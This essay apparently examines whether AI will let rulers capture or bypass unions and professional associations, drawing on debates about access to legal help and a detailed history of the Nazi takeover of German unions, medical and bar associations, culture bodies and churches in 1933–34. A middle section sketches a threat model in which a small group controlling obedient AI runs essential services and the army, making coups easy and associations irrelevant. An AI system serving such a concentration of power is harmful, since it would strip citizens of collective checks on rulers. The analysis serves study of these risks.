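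Lazar and Cuéllar expect something like the first case. They argue that citizens do not need the best AI, only cheap and sufficiently powerful tools, and that competition between AI companies will provide them. This is plausible for work whose value does not depend on what the other side does. A driver who can use AI to read the contract in her own language benefits even if the company has better translators. But in legal disputes, as AI as Normal Technology, a newsletter on the effects of AI, notes, the value of a service is often relative, because a client needs a better case than the opponent's. If both sides can produce ten times as many documents, the union may have to spend what it saved on drafting to answer the company's filings.

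Some uses of AI help only the stronger side. A company that runs the drivers' scheduling app might use AI to work out who is organizing, while the union has no similar way to monitor management. Lazar and Cuéllar warn that agents could give rulers far more surveillance and a perfectly obedient bureaucracy, so they consider strengthening parties, courts and civic associations more urgent than any technical fix. Cheap AI should help most where an association already has legal protection and its members' trust, and least where an employer or ruler can punish people for joining.

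### Professions that leave people unserved

The argument against professional monopolies starts with people who get no help. Arbel (2025) writes in *Judicial Economy in the Age of AI* that Americans never pursue most of their legal claims because of barriers to access. AI sharply lowers the cost of producing legal documents, and Arbel thinks it affects every stage of a dispute, starting with whether people recognize that someone has wronged them.

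Lawyers bear some responsibility for the barriers. AI as Normal Technology attributes high prices partly to professional rules that limit competition and partly to the difficulty of judging a lawyer's quality. In an essay for the Yale Law Journal Forum, the federal judge Stephanos Bibas calls for bar authorities to license less trained helpers, as medicine does with nurse practitioners and midwives, and for faster and cheaper routes into the profession than three years of law school. He accepts that free or low-cost legal help on a massive scale would hurt many lawyers' businesses, but argues that it would help many more people who cannot afford a lawyer now.

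Cheaper documents will not automatically bring more justice. Arbel warns that losses in the delivery of justice might offset the gains in access. A court that receives three times as many claims with the same number of judges must make people wait longer or give each case less attention. That is a reason to reform the courts as well as the bar, but it gives little support to keeping people out of court.

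### Compared to what?

In January 2026, Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University Law School, applied similar reasoning to institutions generally in a reply to Hartzog and Silbey, who argue that AI destroys institutions. Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?* prints his abstract. Perlman mainly objects that any claim that AI does harm needs a baseline, and that Hartzog and Silbey never quite supply one. They seem to compare institutions that use AI with institutions as they ought to be: universities devoted to free inquiry, a press that holds the powerful to account, and courts that treat everyone fairly. Real institutions often fall well short of these ideals. Hartzog and Silbey admit that institutions are fragile and sometimes ineffective, but Perlman thinks they should have examined how bad these problems are and when AI might reduce them.

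Perlman's clearest example is legal help. Someone who can't afford a lawyer must choose between imperfect help from AI and no help, so telling them that a competent lawyer would be better is no use. Perlman considers predictions of a "death sentence" and of utopia both too simple. He recommends judging each use of AI separately, to get the most benefit with the least harm to institutions.

Paul Horwitz, who reviewed both papers for Jotwell, notes that Perlman's law school has embraced AI and that Perlman used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to help draft the reply. Neither fact makes Perlman's argument wrong. Horwitz sees the dispute as partly about how to handle risk, with Perlman weighing harms against benefits and Hartzog and Silbey fearing a loss so large and permanent that society should guard against it in advance. He finds Perlman's question fair but somewhat beside the point, because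 Hartzog and Silbey value institutions for how people work together in them, not only for the services they deliver.

Perlman's question is a good one for anyone who defends the professions, but its answer changes when the subject is power. A tenant facing eviction may have to choose between an AI lawyer and no lawyer. When a government wants to imprison its critics, the relevant comparison is between a country whose lawyers can object together and one whose lawyers cannot. A bar association that overcharges its clients may still be able to object, just as Montesquieu's indolent nobles could still obstruct a king. This does not justify high prices or leaving the tenant without help, but it does mean that better service cannot fully replace the association.

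The same is true of unions. Suppose the bus company dismisses twelve drivers who complained about safety, and each uses an AI service to claim compensation. All twelve might win more than a union lawyer would have got them. But if the service keeps each case private, no driver learns about the other eleven, and the company can treat the payments as a cost of doing business. A union handling the same cases would notice the pattern and could call a strike. The union could also run the AI service itself, so that drivers who came for help with a dismissal would join an organization that can strike.

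## The case that associations are a weak check on power

There are two reasons to doubt that associations restrain power, a belief shared by people who fear that AI will help rulers capture them and people who hope it will make them stronger. First, in parts of interwar Europe, an active club life helped fascist parties recruit. Second, if AI could do the work of soldiers, officials and employees, a ruler might not bother to capture a union, because nothing the union did would matter.

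### The fear of isolated people

After the Second World War, the political philosopher Hannah Arendt and the sociologist William Kornhauser helped develop a theory of "mass society" to explain why democracy had collapsed in much of Europe. *Civil Society and the Collapse of the Weimar Republic* (Berman 1997) describes their reasoning to dispute it. The theory held that industrialization had cut people off from one another and from their traditional ties, and that extremist movements drew them in by offering a place to belong. People who already belonged to several associations had less need of such a movement, and the associations also taught members to restrain themselves and one another. On this account, the Weimar Republic, Germany's first democracy, fell because its associations were too weak, and Hitler's supporters were mostly lonely people with few memberships.

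Robert Putnam, an American political scientist, revived the argument in the 1990s. In *Making Democracy Work* (1993), a study of Italy, he examined why some democracies work better than others and gave much of the credit to associations. He argued that members of a choir or a bird-watching club learn to cooperate and trust people, and that a dense network of such groups, even nonpolitical ones, helps a society voice its interests and act together. Putnam excluded groups built on authority and dependence, so a union that takes its orders from a ruling party would not count.

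### Berman's challenge

Germany had many associations, and Berman argues that they weakened the Weimar Republic.

Her explanation starts with the liberal and conservative parties. After the great inflation of 1922 and 1923, middle-class Germans came to see these parties as tools of big business and put their energy into clubs instead. The Stahlhelm, a veterans' organization, grew to more than half a million members. It drew them from different classes, encouraged them to take part and had a fairly democratic structure, all of which Putnam might have admired, but its program included rearmament and the conquest of more territory.

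Clubs also hardened existing divisions. In *Uncivil Civil Society* (2021), an essay revisiting the article, Berman describes socialists, Catholics and nationalists joining separate hiking and bird-watching clubs. Members learned to cooperate, but mainly with people who already agreed with them.

The Nazi Party won only 2.6 percent of the vote in 1928 but was the largest party in the country four years later. Berman accepts that the Depression, the weak response of other parties and Hitler's political skill all contributed. But the party also deliberately recruited "joiners," people with many memberships and wide acquaintance. They knew how to run meetings and could tell the party what farmers or shopkeepers feared, so that it could adjust its message. In the university town of Marburg, the historian Rudy Koshar traced at least 200 party supporters with 375 ties to other local groups. By January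 1933, a quarter of the town's voluntary associations had at least one party member.

Some of these activists joined clubs to push the party's opponents out of leading positions. The Nazis were thus trying to capture clubs by replacing their leaders while Germany was still a democracy and the party had no power to give clubs orders.

Berman concludes that political institutions matter more than associations. Associations help keep a democracy stable when parties and parliaments can deal with people's grievances, but when they cannot, the skills and contacts people gain in associations are also available to democracy's enemies. The sociologist Max Weber had a related doubt about choirs. He thought a man who sang of powerful feelings every day without ever acting on them easily became a good citizen only in the passive sense.

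Berman's evidence comes from a single country where democracy failed. She claims that the Nazis could not have won over so many people if German associations had been weaker, but one country's history is not enough to test that. *Civil Society and Democracy* (2009) argues that she misread how Germans organized and gave the state too large a role in her explanation.

### Counting clubs in 229 towns

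The sociologist Dylan Riley extended the challenge to other countries. He argued that associations fostered the rise of fascism in Italy, using evidence from 20 regions that *Bowling for Fascism* (Satyanath, Voigtländer and Voth, 2017) summarizes. In Spain, the Catholic Church dominated associations, and they suited a more traditional kind of fascism. Riley's general claim, which is close to Berman's, is that associations can undermine democracy where no well-established parties exist to give them direction. Wellhofer, however, studied Italian election results and found that associations slowed the fascists down, though only in some elections.

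Satyanath and colleagues tested the idea across 229 German towns, using city directories to count the clubs in each. They began with the 547 towns that had more than 10,000 inhabitants in 1925. According to their appendix, 65 of these now lie in Poland or Russia, 170 did not reply to inquiries and 115 had no surviving directory. To the remaining 197 they added 32 smaller places whose directories turned up during the search. They counted 22,127 associations in all, and the towns averaged 2.6 per 1,000 inhabitants. Sports clubs, choirs and veterans' associations were the most common.

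The study measured support for the Nazis using a random sample of party membership cards. It matched 9,169 people who had joined between 1925 and January 1933 to the towns on its list. Because the sampling method changed for people who joined from 1930 onward, the study compared each town with the others within each year, then averaged the results across years.

Towns with an above-median number of clubs per head had 27 percent more new Nazi Party members per head than other towns. Some of this gap could have come from other differences between towns, since small towns had more clubs per head, and Catholics and industrial workers were less drawn to the party. After Satyanath and colleagues adjusted for all three factors, one standard deviation more clubs (about 1.6 extra per 1,000 people) was associated with at least 15 percent faster entry into the party. The party also won more votes in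 towns with more clubs.

The case of Emil Wissner, a salesman in Marburg, suggests how this worked. Wissner had belonged to two gymnastics clubs since 1904. He joined the Nazi Party in 1929 and used his standing in the clubs to recruit many new members for it. People who would have ignored a Nazi speaker in the street listened to him because they had exercised with him for years.

### Did the clubs cause it?

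A third factor, such as a tradition of nationalism or hatred of outsiders, might explain why a town had both many clubs and many Nazis. Satyanath and colleagues ran several checks for this.

Analyzed separately, harmless groups such as chess, hiking and music clubs showed much the same pattern as veterans' associations. So did groups open to people of every background, which Putnam had thought always beneficial. The second result is also a problem for Berman's 2021 essay, which recommends associations that bridge social divides.

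The study also followed each town over time. Existing Nazi Party members brought in new ones faster where there were more clubs, especially before 1929, when the party was small and few people had met a member. Because this analysis compares each town with itself, a fixed local tradition cannot explain the whole result.

Another test used attacks on Jews during the Black Death as a rough measure of deep-rooted antisemitism, because towns that attacked their Jewish communities in 1348–50 were more likely to see such attacks in the 1920s. The towns with medieval attacks did not have more clubs than other towns.

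For their most ambitious check, Satyanath and colleagues used the number of gymnasts each town had in 1863 and the number of singers it sent to a festival in Nuremberg in 1861. Clubs tend to last, so these numbers help predict how many clubs a town had in the 1920s. Towns with higher predicted club counts tended to have faster party entry, and the estimated effect was two to four times larger than in the simple comparison. The researchers think this is because the 1860s figures count people, while the directories count only clubs.

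The method is valid only if the old clubs affected Nazi recruitment solely by leaving more clubs behind. If they also passed on an aggressive nationalism, the estimate would be too high. But many early clubs supported the liberal revolution of 1848, and towns with more club members in the 1860s did not vote more for nationalist parties before the First World War. A more serious weakness is that when only towns in the same German state are compared, the main estimate falls by about half and the one based on the 1860s is no longer statistically significant.

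Overall, the evidence that clubs helped the Nazis recruit is good, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

### Where the effect disappeared

Some states in Weimar Germany's federation had much steadier governments than others. Satyanath and colleagues scored each state on how long its longest-serving government and party held office, and on how much of the time at least one of the main democratic parties governed. They treated Prussia separately because it contained about half the towns.

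| Towns in | Number of towns | Change in party entry for one standard deviation more clubs |
|---|---|---|
| States with unstable governments | 58 | 0.44 standard deviations faster |
| Prussia | 119 | 0.14 faster, not statistically significant |
| Other states with stable governments | 48 | almost none |

This supports Berman's view that the effect of associations depends on politics. Satyanath and colleagues suggest that people in stable states had more reason to trust democracy. In Prussia, the same democratic coalition governed from 1919 to 1932, helped by a rule that let parliament remove a government only if it agreed on a new one.

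Policing may also explain the difference, as well as trust. Prussia cracked down on the Nazis' paramilitary force, banned political uniforms and barred Hitler from speaking there for long periods. Clubs may have mattered less because the police made it harder for the party to recruit overall. The comparison cannot separate the effect of trust from that of policing, and it rests on a small number of states that differed in other ways.

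The study also provides little evidence about associations that can stop a ruler from acting. It leaves out political and religious bodies, and its list of associations has no category for trade unions or professional bodies. Workers' associations had a smaller and less reliable link with Nazi recruitment than other clubs, although the difference could be due to chance. The findings are therefore a reason to doubt that choirs and gymnastics clubs can protect democracy by themselves, but they do not show that a strong drivers' union or medical association would have done the same harm.

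### Evidence from many countries

Associations look better in comparisons between countries. *Civil Society, Party Institutionalization, and Democratic Breakdown in the Interwar Period* (Cornell, Møller and colleagues, 2016) examined every democracy between the two world wars, using the Varieties of Democracy project's year-by-year expert ratings of each country's institutions. Democracies with a vibrant civil society were generally more likely to survive, whether their parties were strong or weak. That contradicts Berman and Riley, who expect associations to be dangerous where parties are weak.

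In the same project's data for the whole period from 1900 to 2010, a democracy whose associations were one standard deviation more active also had a roughly 60 percent lower risk of breakdown. Active associations probably deter attempts to overthrow a democracy, because anyone planning one must expect more resistance where people are organized. But they seem to offer little protection against civil war.

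These findings are compatible with the German ones. All 229 towns belonged to the same republic, so comparing them cannot show whether the republic would have lasted longer with fewer clubs. Clubs could have sped up Nazi recruitment in Marburg without determining whether the republic survived. The comparisons between countries do cover democratic survival, but they cannot easily isolate the effect of associations, because countries with active associations differ from others in many ways. Experts may also rate a country's associations more harshly when they know that its democracy later fell. Germany looks more like an exception than the rule, though the consequences there were terrible.

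More recent cases show when organized resistance succeeds. Beissinger, in *Civil Society Resistance to Democratic Backsliding*, studied 24 countries where elected leaders had gradually weakened democracy, mostly by legal means. By the end of 2022, half of those leaders had lost power, including all five who were unpopular and governed countries where the courts and parliament were still fairly independent. The leaders who stayed in power had held office for ten years on average, and nearly all had faced large protests.

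Beissinger concludes that resistance is most likely to succeed before a leader captures courts and elections. He also notes that churches, trade unions and veterans' groups have supported such leaders. As Berman would expect, an active association will not necessarily oppose them.

### Ignoring associations instead of capturing them

All of these leaders needed voters, officials and police. A newer doubt is whether associations could check a ruler who, because of AI, did not need them. Few writers state this as an argument against worrying about capture, but it follows from what both Longview and Kulveit et al. say about AI replacing the people rulers depend on.

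Suppose AI systems ran a country's buses, hospitals, tax offices and army, and obeyed one small group. The bus drivers' union could keep its building, elect its own officers and vote to strike. The group would not need to stop a strike, because the buses would keep running. Leaving the union alone would also make the country look free, whereas capturing it would take effort and might provoke people.

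On this view, anyone worried about power concentration should pay more attention to coups and wealth. A coup normally requires many people to act together, and each officer hesitates because others may not join. Obedient machines would not hesitate, and a protest strike afterward would change little. Wealth matters because ownership of capital is much more concentrated than the ability to work. If machines did most of the work, income and influence would move to whoever owned them, without anyone having to take over an association.

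The argument also makes the German evidence less relevant. The Nazis wanted members because they were a small party that needed votes, dues and volunteers. A small group with enough obedient AI would not need a mass following, so the clubs in a town would neither help it much nor obstruct it.

### What associations can do without withholding work

Besides organizing strikes, associations spread news and help a government's opponents agree on what to do, which can bring down a leader even when nobody withholds their labor.

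In South Korea, huge protests over a corruption scandal pushed parliament to impeach President Park Geun-hye in 2016. Her party was the largest in parliament and should have been able to block the vote, but her approval rating had dropped to 4 percent, and almost half of its members voted for impeachment. In the Czech Republic, a movement called Million Moments for Democracy worked to raise turnout at the 2021 election, and Beissinger credits the extra voters with the narrow defeat of Prime Minister Andrej Babiš. Both campaigns depended on politicians who could still lose office, rather than on people stopping work.

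Venezuela offers a partial test of whether a ruler with independent income ignores associations. Its government had oil money, but when business and labor organizations challenged it, it eventually built its own network of organizations to replace them, so it clearly thought associations mattered. The test is only partial because the government, unlike the ruler in the argument, still relied on human soldiers and officials.

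Organizing may also be hard to replace with technology. Beissinger observes that digital media are very good at gathering large crowds with little organization, but poor at producing the shared strategy that older movements could manage. An association that has met for years is more likely to know what to do after a protest ends.

This reply has a limit. As Beissinger states, resistance works only when the institutions and publics it targets can be influenced. Informing voters achieves little if elections no longer count, and persuading soldiers achieves nothing if there are none. The bypass argument is therefore strongest once AI has replaced nearly everyone a ruler needs. Before then, a group trying to reach that position would still depend on legislators, engineers, officers and voters, whom associations could warn and help to act together. Capture therefore matters during the transition,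 because a group with such plans would have good reason to silence the bodies most likely to notice them.

### Where the three views part

Evidence could help settle five disagreements among those who fear capture, those who expect AI to strengthen associations, and those who think associations are a weak check on power.

1. Does capture need force? Those who fear capture think a company could gain control simply by running the AI that an association relies on. Optimists expect competition between suppliers to prevent this, which would leave threats and laws as the main dangers. The Nazis gained influence in Marburg's clubs just by joining them, but a member in one club out of four is a long way from lasting control.
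2. What does a captured body still do? If it carries orders to its members and brings back news of their complaints, a ruler has reason to keep it. If AI can do both jobs, skeptics would expect rulers to let it wither.
3. Why did some bodies hold out? Optimists would look first to legal protection and trust among members. Those who fear capture would look to the ruler's need for the members' work, which AI could remove. Berman would ask how strong the surrounding parties and parliaments were.
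4. Do AI suppliers gain control over the associations that use their systems? Hadshar's scenario assumes that they do, at least in political parties. Lazar and Cuéllar expect cheap tools from many companies to be good enough. Skeptics reply that a supplier rich enough to matter could get its way without bothering with a union.
5. Does refusal keep its force? Skeptics assume that AI will replace drivers, doctors and officials completely. If that never happens, or happens slowly, rulers will go on needing people who can say no together.

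## How German institutions were taken over in 1933 and 1934

Adolf Hitler became chancellor of Germany on 30 January 1933. By the end of 1934 his regime had dissolved or taken over nearly every national association outside the churches. This process, known as *Gleichschaltung* (coordination), covered town councils, the civil service, unions, professions and clubs. Because the regime took over such different bodies within a few months, the German case is unusually good evidence on whether capture needs force.

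The Nazi regime imposed some coordination by law or violence. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's encyclopedia article *Gleichschaltung* also describes *Selbstgleichschaltung*, or self-coordination, in which Germans brought their own institutions into line. An association might change its leaders, rules or membership to suit the regime before anyone forced it to. Hitler remarked that everything was going "much faster than we ever dared to hope."

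All of these institutions made their choices under threat. After an arson attack on the parliament building, a decree of 28 February suspended free speech and due process, and the police could hold opponents without trial in "protective custody." Hanauske-Abel's study of German medicine in 1933, *Not a Slippery Slope or Sudden Subversion*, reports that they were holding 26,700 people by July. The Enabling Act of 24 March let Hitler make laws without parliament. By the end of May the Nazis had also removed about 500 senior local officials and 70 mayors, according to the notes to *The So-Called Coordination*, a 1933 photograph by Joseph Schorer.

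### The unions offer terms

The largest union body, the General German Trade Union Federation, was close to the Social Democratic Party. In 1920 it had called a general strike that helped defeat a military coup in Berlin within days. A strike was much riskier in 1933. More than six million Germans had been out of work a year earlier, so employers could easily replace strikers. Years of unemployment had already weakened the unions, according to the document collection German History in Documents and Images.

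The federation's leaders decided to wait, hoping Hitler's government would soon fall, as several before it had. They told members to "keep calm," according to the metalworkers' union IG Metall in *When the Nazis raided the union headquarters* (2023). The chairman, Theodor Leipart, declared the federation politically neutral and distanced it from the Social Democrats. On 21 March the federation announced that unions had to do their social work under any kind of state, and that it was willing to discuss changing its own form. Leipart sent the statement to Hitler, who ignored it.

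The unions also urged members to march on May Day, which the government had made a national holiday. On 28 April the leaders of the socialist, Christian and liberal unions set up a joint leadership to prepare a merger. Under their resolution, the *Beschluss des "Führerkreises der vereinigten Gewerkschaften" vom 28. April 1933*, the joint leadership could make decisions binding on all the unions, and no union was to negotiate separately. The union leaders did not know that a Nazi committee had been planning since early April to eliminate every union.

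### Ley's circular and the raids of 2 May

The *Circular by Robert Ley on the Action to "Coordinate" the Free Trade Unions* (1933), dated 21 April, set the operation for 10 a.m. on 2 May. Ley, chief of staff of the Nazi Party's political organization, instructed regional party leaders to use the SA, the party's brown-shirted paramilitary force, and the SS to occupy union headquarters, local offices and the branches of the workers' bank.

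Ley planned to arrest only the union chairmen, the district secretaries and the bank's branch directors. He wanted the chairmen of local committees and the ordinary employees to keep working under Nazi commissioners, who would take over all dealings with the authorities and countersign every payment. Union accounts would stay frozen until 56 hours after the raids began. The usual support payments then had to resume without fail, so that members would not become uneasy. Ley also ordered mass meetings to assure workers that their rights were safe and that the action was aimed only at an outdated system.

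Ley's plan kept the services that members relied on and removed the people who could call a strike. It had no legal basis. Prosecutors at Nuremberg later pointed out that Ley had issued the order in the name of the party, not the government, according to the trial record on the history site PHDN (1945).

Some local Nazis acted before the planned date of 2 May. In Göttingen, the SA had occupied the union hall by 27 April, according to newspaper headlines collected by the education site NiBiS (2024). On 2 May, the Nazis arrested, tortured or murdered many union officials, according to the German parliament's briefing *Die Zerschlagung der freien Gewerkschaften am 2. Mai 1933* (Bundestag, 2008). Gustav Schiefer, who chaired the federation's Munich branch, was beaten and then sent to the Dachau concentration camp, according to the Holocaust Memorial Day Trust's *2 May 1933*. *Trade Unions Now*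 (1933), in New Zealand's Evening Post, reported on 3 May that the raids had hit unions with more than five million members and that Leipart was among fifty leaders arrested.

Eight days after the raids, Hitler spoke at the founding of the German Labour Front, as the weekly Jungle World recounts. Ley ran the Front, which brought employers and workers into one organization tied to the party. German workers now belonged to a much larger organization than before, but it could not refuse anything on their behalf. State-appointed "trustees of labour" settled pay and contracts, so the Front did not bargain over wages. Its leisure program, Strength through Joy, offered subsidized holidays, music lessons and concert tickets.

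### The doctors move before the law

The two largest medical associations, the Hartmannbund and the Deutscher Ärztevereinsbund, shared an elected president, Alfons Stauder. Hanauske-Abel uses the medical journals of 1933 to reconstruct what they did. On 21 March Stauder met Nazi colleagues in Munich, then telegraphed Hitler that the profession's main organizations "gladly" placed themselves at the new government's service. Two days later the associations decided to act against their Jewish members. On 24 March the physician Gerhard Wagner became their Nazi commissioner. On 30 March Stauder announced at a meeting that he would resign in Wagner's favor, and those present approved unanimously.

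By 6 April the leading journal, *Deutsches Ärzteblatt*, had reported that the associations had removed nearly all Jewish doctors from their councils and committees. The government did not issue its first decree against "non-Aryan" doctors until 22 April. (The Nazis applied this term to anyone with a Jewish parent or grandparent.) The decree restricted these doctors' right to treat insured patients, on whom many practices depended. Karl Haedenkamp, the Hartmannbund's executive director, had helped write it.

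Conviction was part of the reason. In November 1932, before Hitler took office, the two associations had asked the government for a law permitting and regulating sterilization on eugenic grounds. Money was also a motive. Doctors' average taxable income had fallen by 34 percent in the Depression, and Haedenkamp openly described the new rules as a way to create work within the profession. In a year, the number of Jewish doctors certified to treat insured patients fell from 5,308 to 3,641. Doctors' average income rose by 11.3 percent over the next twelve months. The economic recovery must explain some of the increase, but doctors' incomes rose faster than lawyers'.

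Doctors also hoped that the Nazis would weaken the health insurers, according to *The Nazification of German physicians, 1918-1937*. KV Baden-Württemberg, an association of insurance doctors, gives the same motive in an account of the profession's past and describes the associations' conduct as obedience in advance.

Fear is harder to find in these sources, but it may still have been present. Medical journals printed what the leaders wanted members to read, and Haedenkamp was editing *Deutsches Ärzteblatt* by July. A unanimous vote in late March 1933 shows only that nobody objected aloud. Other records might have revealed more, but in 1986 the German Chamber of Physicians admitted it had destroyed documents about its collusion with the regime.

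The formal merger took much longer. A law passed in December 1935 abolished both associations and created a single Reich chamber under Wagner, which doctors had to join. By then Nazis had led the associations for more than two and a half years.

### The lawyers hesitate

The German Bar Association resisted a little at first. On 26 March its board refused to merge with the Nazi lawyers' league because the league would not admit Jewish members (Ledford, *German Lawyers and the State in the Weimar Republic*, 1995). The board had also welcomed the new government that month as a strengthening of national feeling. In April the association's president, Rudolf Dix, asked its Jewish board members to resign (Troidl, *Lehren aus der Vergangenheit für die Anwaltschaft der Zukunft*, 2026). A new board took over on 18 May, and the association joined the Nazi league as a body.

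On 30 September the association adopted a charter that excluded "non-Aryan" lawyers. About 3,000 of its 15,000 members were Jewish, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Jewish Lawyers Ousted from Reich Association*. In December the association formally dissolved itself.

The charter was stricter than the state's rules. The *Law About Bar Admissions* (Reichsgesetzblatt, 7 April 1933) allowed the state to withdraw "non-Aryan" lawyers' licenses, but exempted those who had qualified before the First World War or fought at the front. Fritz Dispeker, a Munich lawyer and veteran, kept his license. The bar association expelled him anyway, in a registered letter of 4 December that Weik describes in *Expulsion of Fritz Dispeker from the German Bar Association*. He gradually lost his clients and closed his practice in 1936.

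Lawyers had more visible reasons for fear than doctors did. On 11 March SA men stormed the courthouse in Breslau and assaulted Jewish lawyers and judges. Three days later the court's president announced that only 17 of 364 Jewish lawyers could still appear there, as German History in Documents and Images recounts. On 3 April the regional lawyers' chamber in Celle, which regulated the profession, refused Berlin's demand that it dissolve itself. It also rejected the resignation of its only Jewish board member. The Nazis took control of the board at a members' meeting with SA men standing at the back of the room. Ledford adds that the meeting was open to the public, which broke the chamber's rules.

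The regime also created the Reich Chamber of Lawyers in March 1933. Schäfer (2026) explains in *Die Reichs-Rechtsanwaltskammer als Institution des Unrechts* that lawyers in the Weimar Republic had already wanted a national chamber to govern their own profession. Two of the idea's early supporters, Max Friedlaender and Kurt Rosenfeld, were of Jewish descent. Under its Nazi president, Reinhard Neubert, the chamber drafted measures to stop lawyers who had lost their licenses from giving legal advice, and then to expel the remaining Jewish lawyers. Much of what it proposed later became law.

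From 1936 every lawyer belonged directly to the Reich chamber, and the regional chambers took orders from it. The Justice Ministry supervised all of the Reich chamber's work. Lawyers who had expected to profit from their colleagues' exclusion were disappointed, because fees stayed low, the state cut the rates for representing poor clients, and tax advisers and accountants took some of their business.

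### The Culture Chamber and the right to work

Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, founded the Reich Culture Chamber in September 1933. It had separate divisions for literature, music, theater, radio, film, the fine arts and the press, and only members could work in these fields. A decree of 1 November let the chamber reject or expel anyone it considered unreliable or unsuited to the work. A violinist who displeased the regime could therefore lose her career without a trial or a ban on any particular concert.

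The Reich Culture Chamber had a legal monopoly and controlled each person's license. The regime did not need raids or artists' enthusiasm, because refusing to join meant giving up paid work. Many artists did welcome the chamber. They had suffered badly in the Depression and had wanted a professional body to protect them from untrained competitors. The composer Richard Strauss agreed to lead the music division. The chamber expelled most of its Jewish members later, mainly in 1935, and could do so largely by letter because it had files on everyone in each field by then. Schäfer notes that the Reich Chamber of Lawyers copied the Culture Chamber's structure when it reorganized in 1936.

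### What happened to clubs in small towns

The best-known local study is William Sheridan Allen's *The Nazi Seizure of Power* (1965), about Northeim, a town in what is now Lower Saxony. Allen spent two years reading local newspapers and archives, and he interviewed residents. According to Bergerson's *All Politics is Local* (2008), Allen argued that the seizure of power happened "largely from below," through local Nazis who knew their neighbors well. Northeim was not typical, since the Nazis won almost two-thirds of its vote in 1932, but Bergerson thinks that its residents and local Nazis dealt with each other much as people did elsewhere.

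Allen describes how the Nazis dissolved the workers' clubs, merged others and put party members in charge of many of the rest. The orders came from the central government through regional party leaders, according to a review by Fletcher (2002), but local Nazis decided how to carry them out. Allen writes that terror and rumor destroyed trust, so people withdrew from one another even where a club survived. He called this "atomization." One resident told him that the town had no social life left, not even a bowling club.

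Social pressure continued after the clubs submitted. In 1935 Northeim's mayor, who was also the local party leader, wrote to a young woman because she had not raised her arm during the anthem at a ceremony for Hitler's birthday. The town was small enough that everyone at the ceremony could see who had saluted. The review site Mal Warwick on Books quotes the mayor's letter.

Records from Nordheim, a different town in southwestern Germany, show that the Nazis first destroyed clubs with ties to the labor movement. Police seized the local Social Democrats' funds on 10 May 1933. Over the following weeks and months, the authorities closed the Workers' Gymnastics Club, the Workers' Sports Club and a workers' choir called Lasallia, according to the local history published by Gemeinde Nordheim.

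Middle-class clubs usually survived longer. Many were already nationalist, like the regional choral association studied by Harbeke, so they had less to change. The national gymnasts' federation tried hard to please the regime, and decided in April 1933 to expel its Jewish members. It still had to dissolve on 18 April 1936, as a Bundestag study records, because the Nazis wanted all sport in an organization of their own.

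### The Protestant churches

The Nazis nearly captured Germany's Protestant churches by winning an election. The 28 regional churches together claimed almost two-thirds of the population as members. A movement called the German Christians wanted to unite them under a Reich bishop, adapt their teaching to Nazi ideas and remove clergy of Jewish descent. In July 1933 the government approved a new national church constitution and called elections for 23 July, which left opponents little more than a week to campaign. Police seized some of the opponents' leaflets, and Hitler endorsed the German Christians on the radio the night before the election. The German Christians won about two-thirds of the vote.

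In early September the winners used the synod of the largest regional church to bar "non-Aryans," and men married to them, from serving as clergy. Later that month a national synod elected Ludwig Müller, Hitler's candidate, as Reich bishop. In December Müller handed the Protestant youth groups, which had several hundred thousand members, to the Hitler Youth.

But the German Christians could not make the clergy obey them. The Berlin pastor Martin Niemöller founded the Pastors' Emergency League in September to oppose the ban on colleagues of Jewish descent. The league grew rapidly after a speaker at a German Christian rally in November demanded that the church give up the Old Testament. By January 1934 it had about 7,000 members, more than a third of Protestant pastors. In May 1934 delegates from many regional churches met at Barmen and adopted a declaration rejecting state control of the church's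 message. That October their movement, the Confessing Church, set up its own governing bodies.

That same autumn, Müller's administration tried to take over the churches of Bavaria and Württemberg, where the bishops had kept their posts. The authorities put both bishops under house arrest. Churchgoers demonstrated in the streets, and within weeks Hitler had the bishops released and received them in Berlin. Pastors and congregations had forced the regime to retreat, which the captured associations could no longer do.

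The Confessing Church defended a narrow cause: its doctrine, its right to appoint and discipline its own clergy, and pastors of Jewish descent. Its Barmen declaration did not mention the persecution of Jews. Many members had voted for Hitler or supported his foreign policy, and Niemöller congratulated him when Germany left the League of Nations in October 1933. In 1936 some of the movement's leaders privately protested to Hitler about hatred of Jews and the concentration camps, but the church as a whole never organized opposition to either.

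### How long each step took

| Institution | New leaders | Exclusion of Jews | Merger or dissolution | Compulsory membership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical associations | 24–30 March 1933 | From 23 March 1933 | Law of December 1935 | Reich chamber, 1936 |
| Unions | 2 May 1933 | Part of the takeover | Labour Front, 10 May 1933 | In practice, soon afterward |
| Bar association | 18 May 1933 | Board in April 1933, all members by 30 September | 27 December 1933 | Reich chamber, directly from 1936 |
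| Culture Chamber | Appointed when it opened in November 1933 | Mainly 1935 | Absorbed existing bodies from 1933 | From the start |
| Protestant churches | July–September 1933 | Clergy of the largest church, September 1933 | Youth groups only, December 1933 | None |

The steps and their order varied between institutions. The Culture Chamber came closest to the full sequence of a new law, new leaders, the exclusion of a minority, a merger and compulsory membership, although most of its expulsions came after membership had become compulsory. Ley seized the unions without any law, and the doctors began excluding Jewish colleagues a month before the first decree against Jewish doctors.

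Changing the leaders was usually the quickest step. The doctors had a Nazi commissioner 53 days after Hitler took office and the unions had one after 92 days, while the bar association had a new board after 108. Mergers took from eight days for the unions to more than two years for the doctors, because the regime was in less of a hurry to reorganize a body that already obeyed it.

Excluding Jewish members was popular with many of those who remained because it reduced competition and opened up posts for them. It also made the institution complicit, so turning back became harder. A medical association that had expelled its Jewish members was in a weak position to ask the same government to respect its independence.

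### How much was self-coordination

Most of the medical associations' takeover was self-coordination. The associations acted before the government ordered them to, and their leaders boasted of it in print. Historians and the professions have long disagreed about how much of the takeover was voluntary. Karsten Vilmar, who led the German Chamber of Physicians when Hanauske-Abel wrote, blamed "at the very best 400" people for the crimes of Nazi medicine. He said that by the time doctors could see clearly, it was too late, but the dates of the associations' actions are strong evidence against his account.

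The bar was a more mixed case. Troidl argues that the Nazis often hardly needed to apply pressure, and counts the bar association among the bodies that submitted voluntarily. Ledford describes a takeover directed from Berlin, in which the old leaders gave way to younger Nazi lawyers. The exclusions in the September charter fit Troidl's account because they went further than the law required. The meeting in Celle fits Ledford's better, because the board there had refused to give in and lost control in a room full of SA men.

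For small towns, the dispute is partly about what people knew. Allen considered violence the main factor in Northeim, and he accepted residents' claims that they had not understood what Nazism would mean. Bergerson thinks Allen trusted them too much, because they had adjusted their behavior closely to what Hitler wanted. Later historians have put more weight on conviction. Both explanations can apply to the same choir, since one singer might have voted for a Nazi chairman out of conviction and another out of fear after seeing what happened to the workers' clubs.

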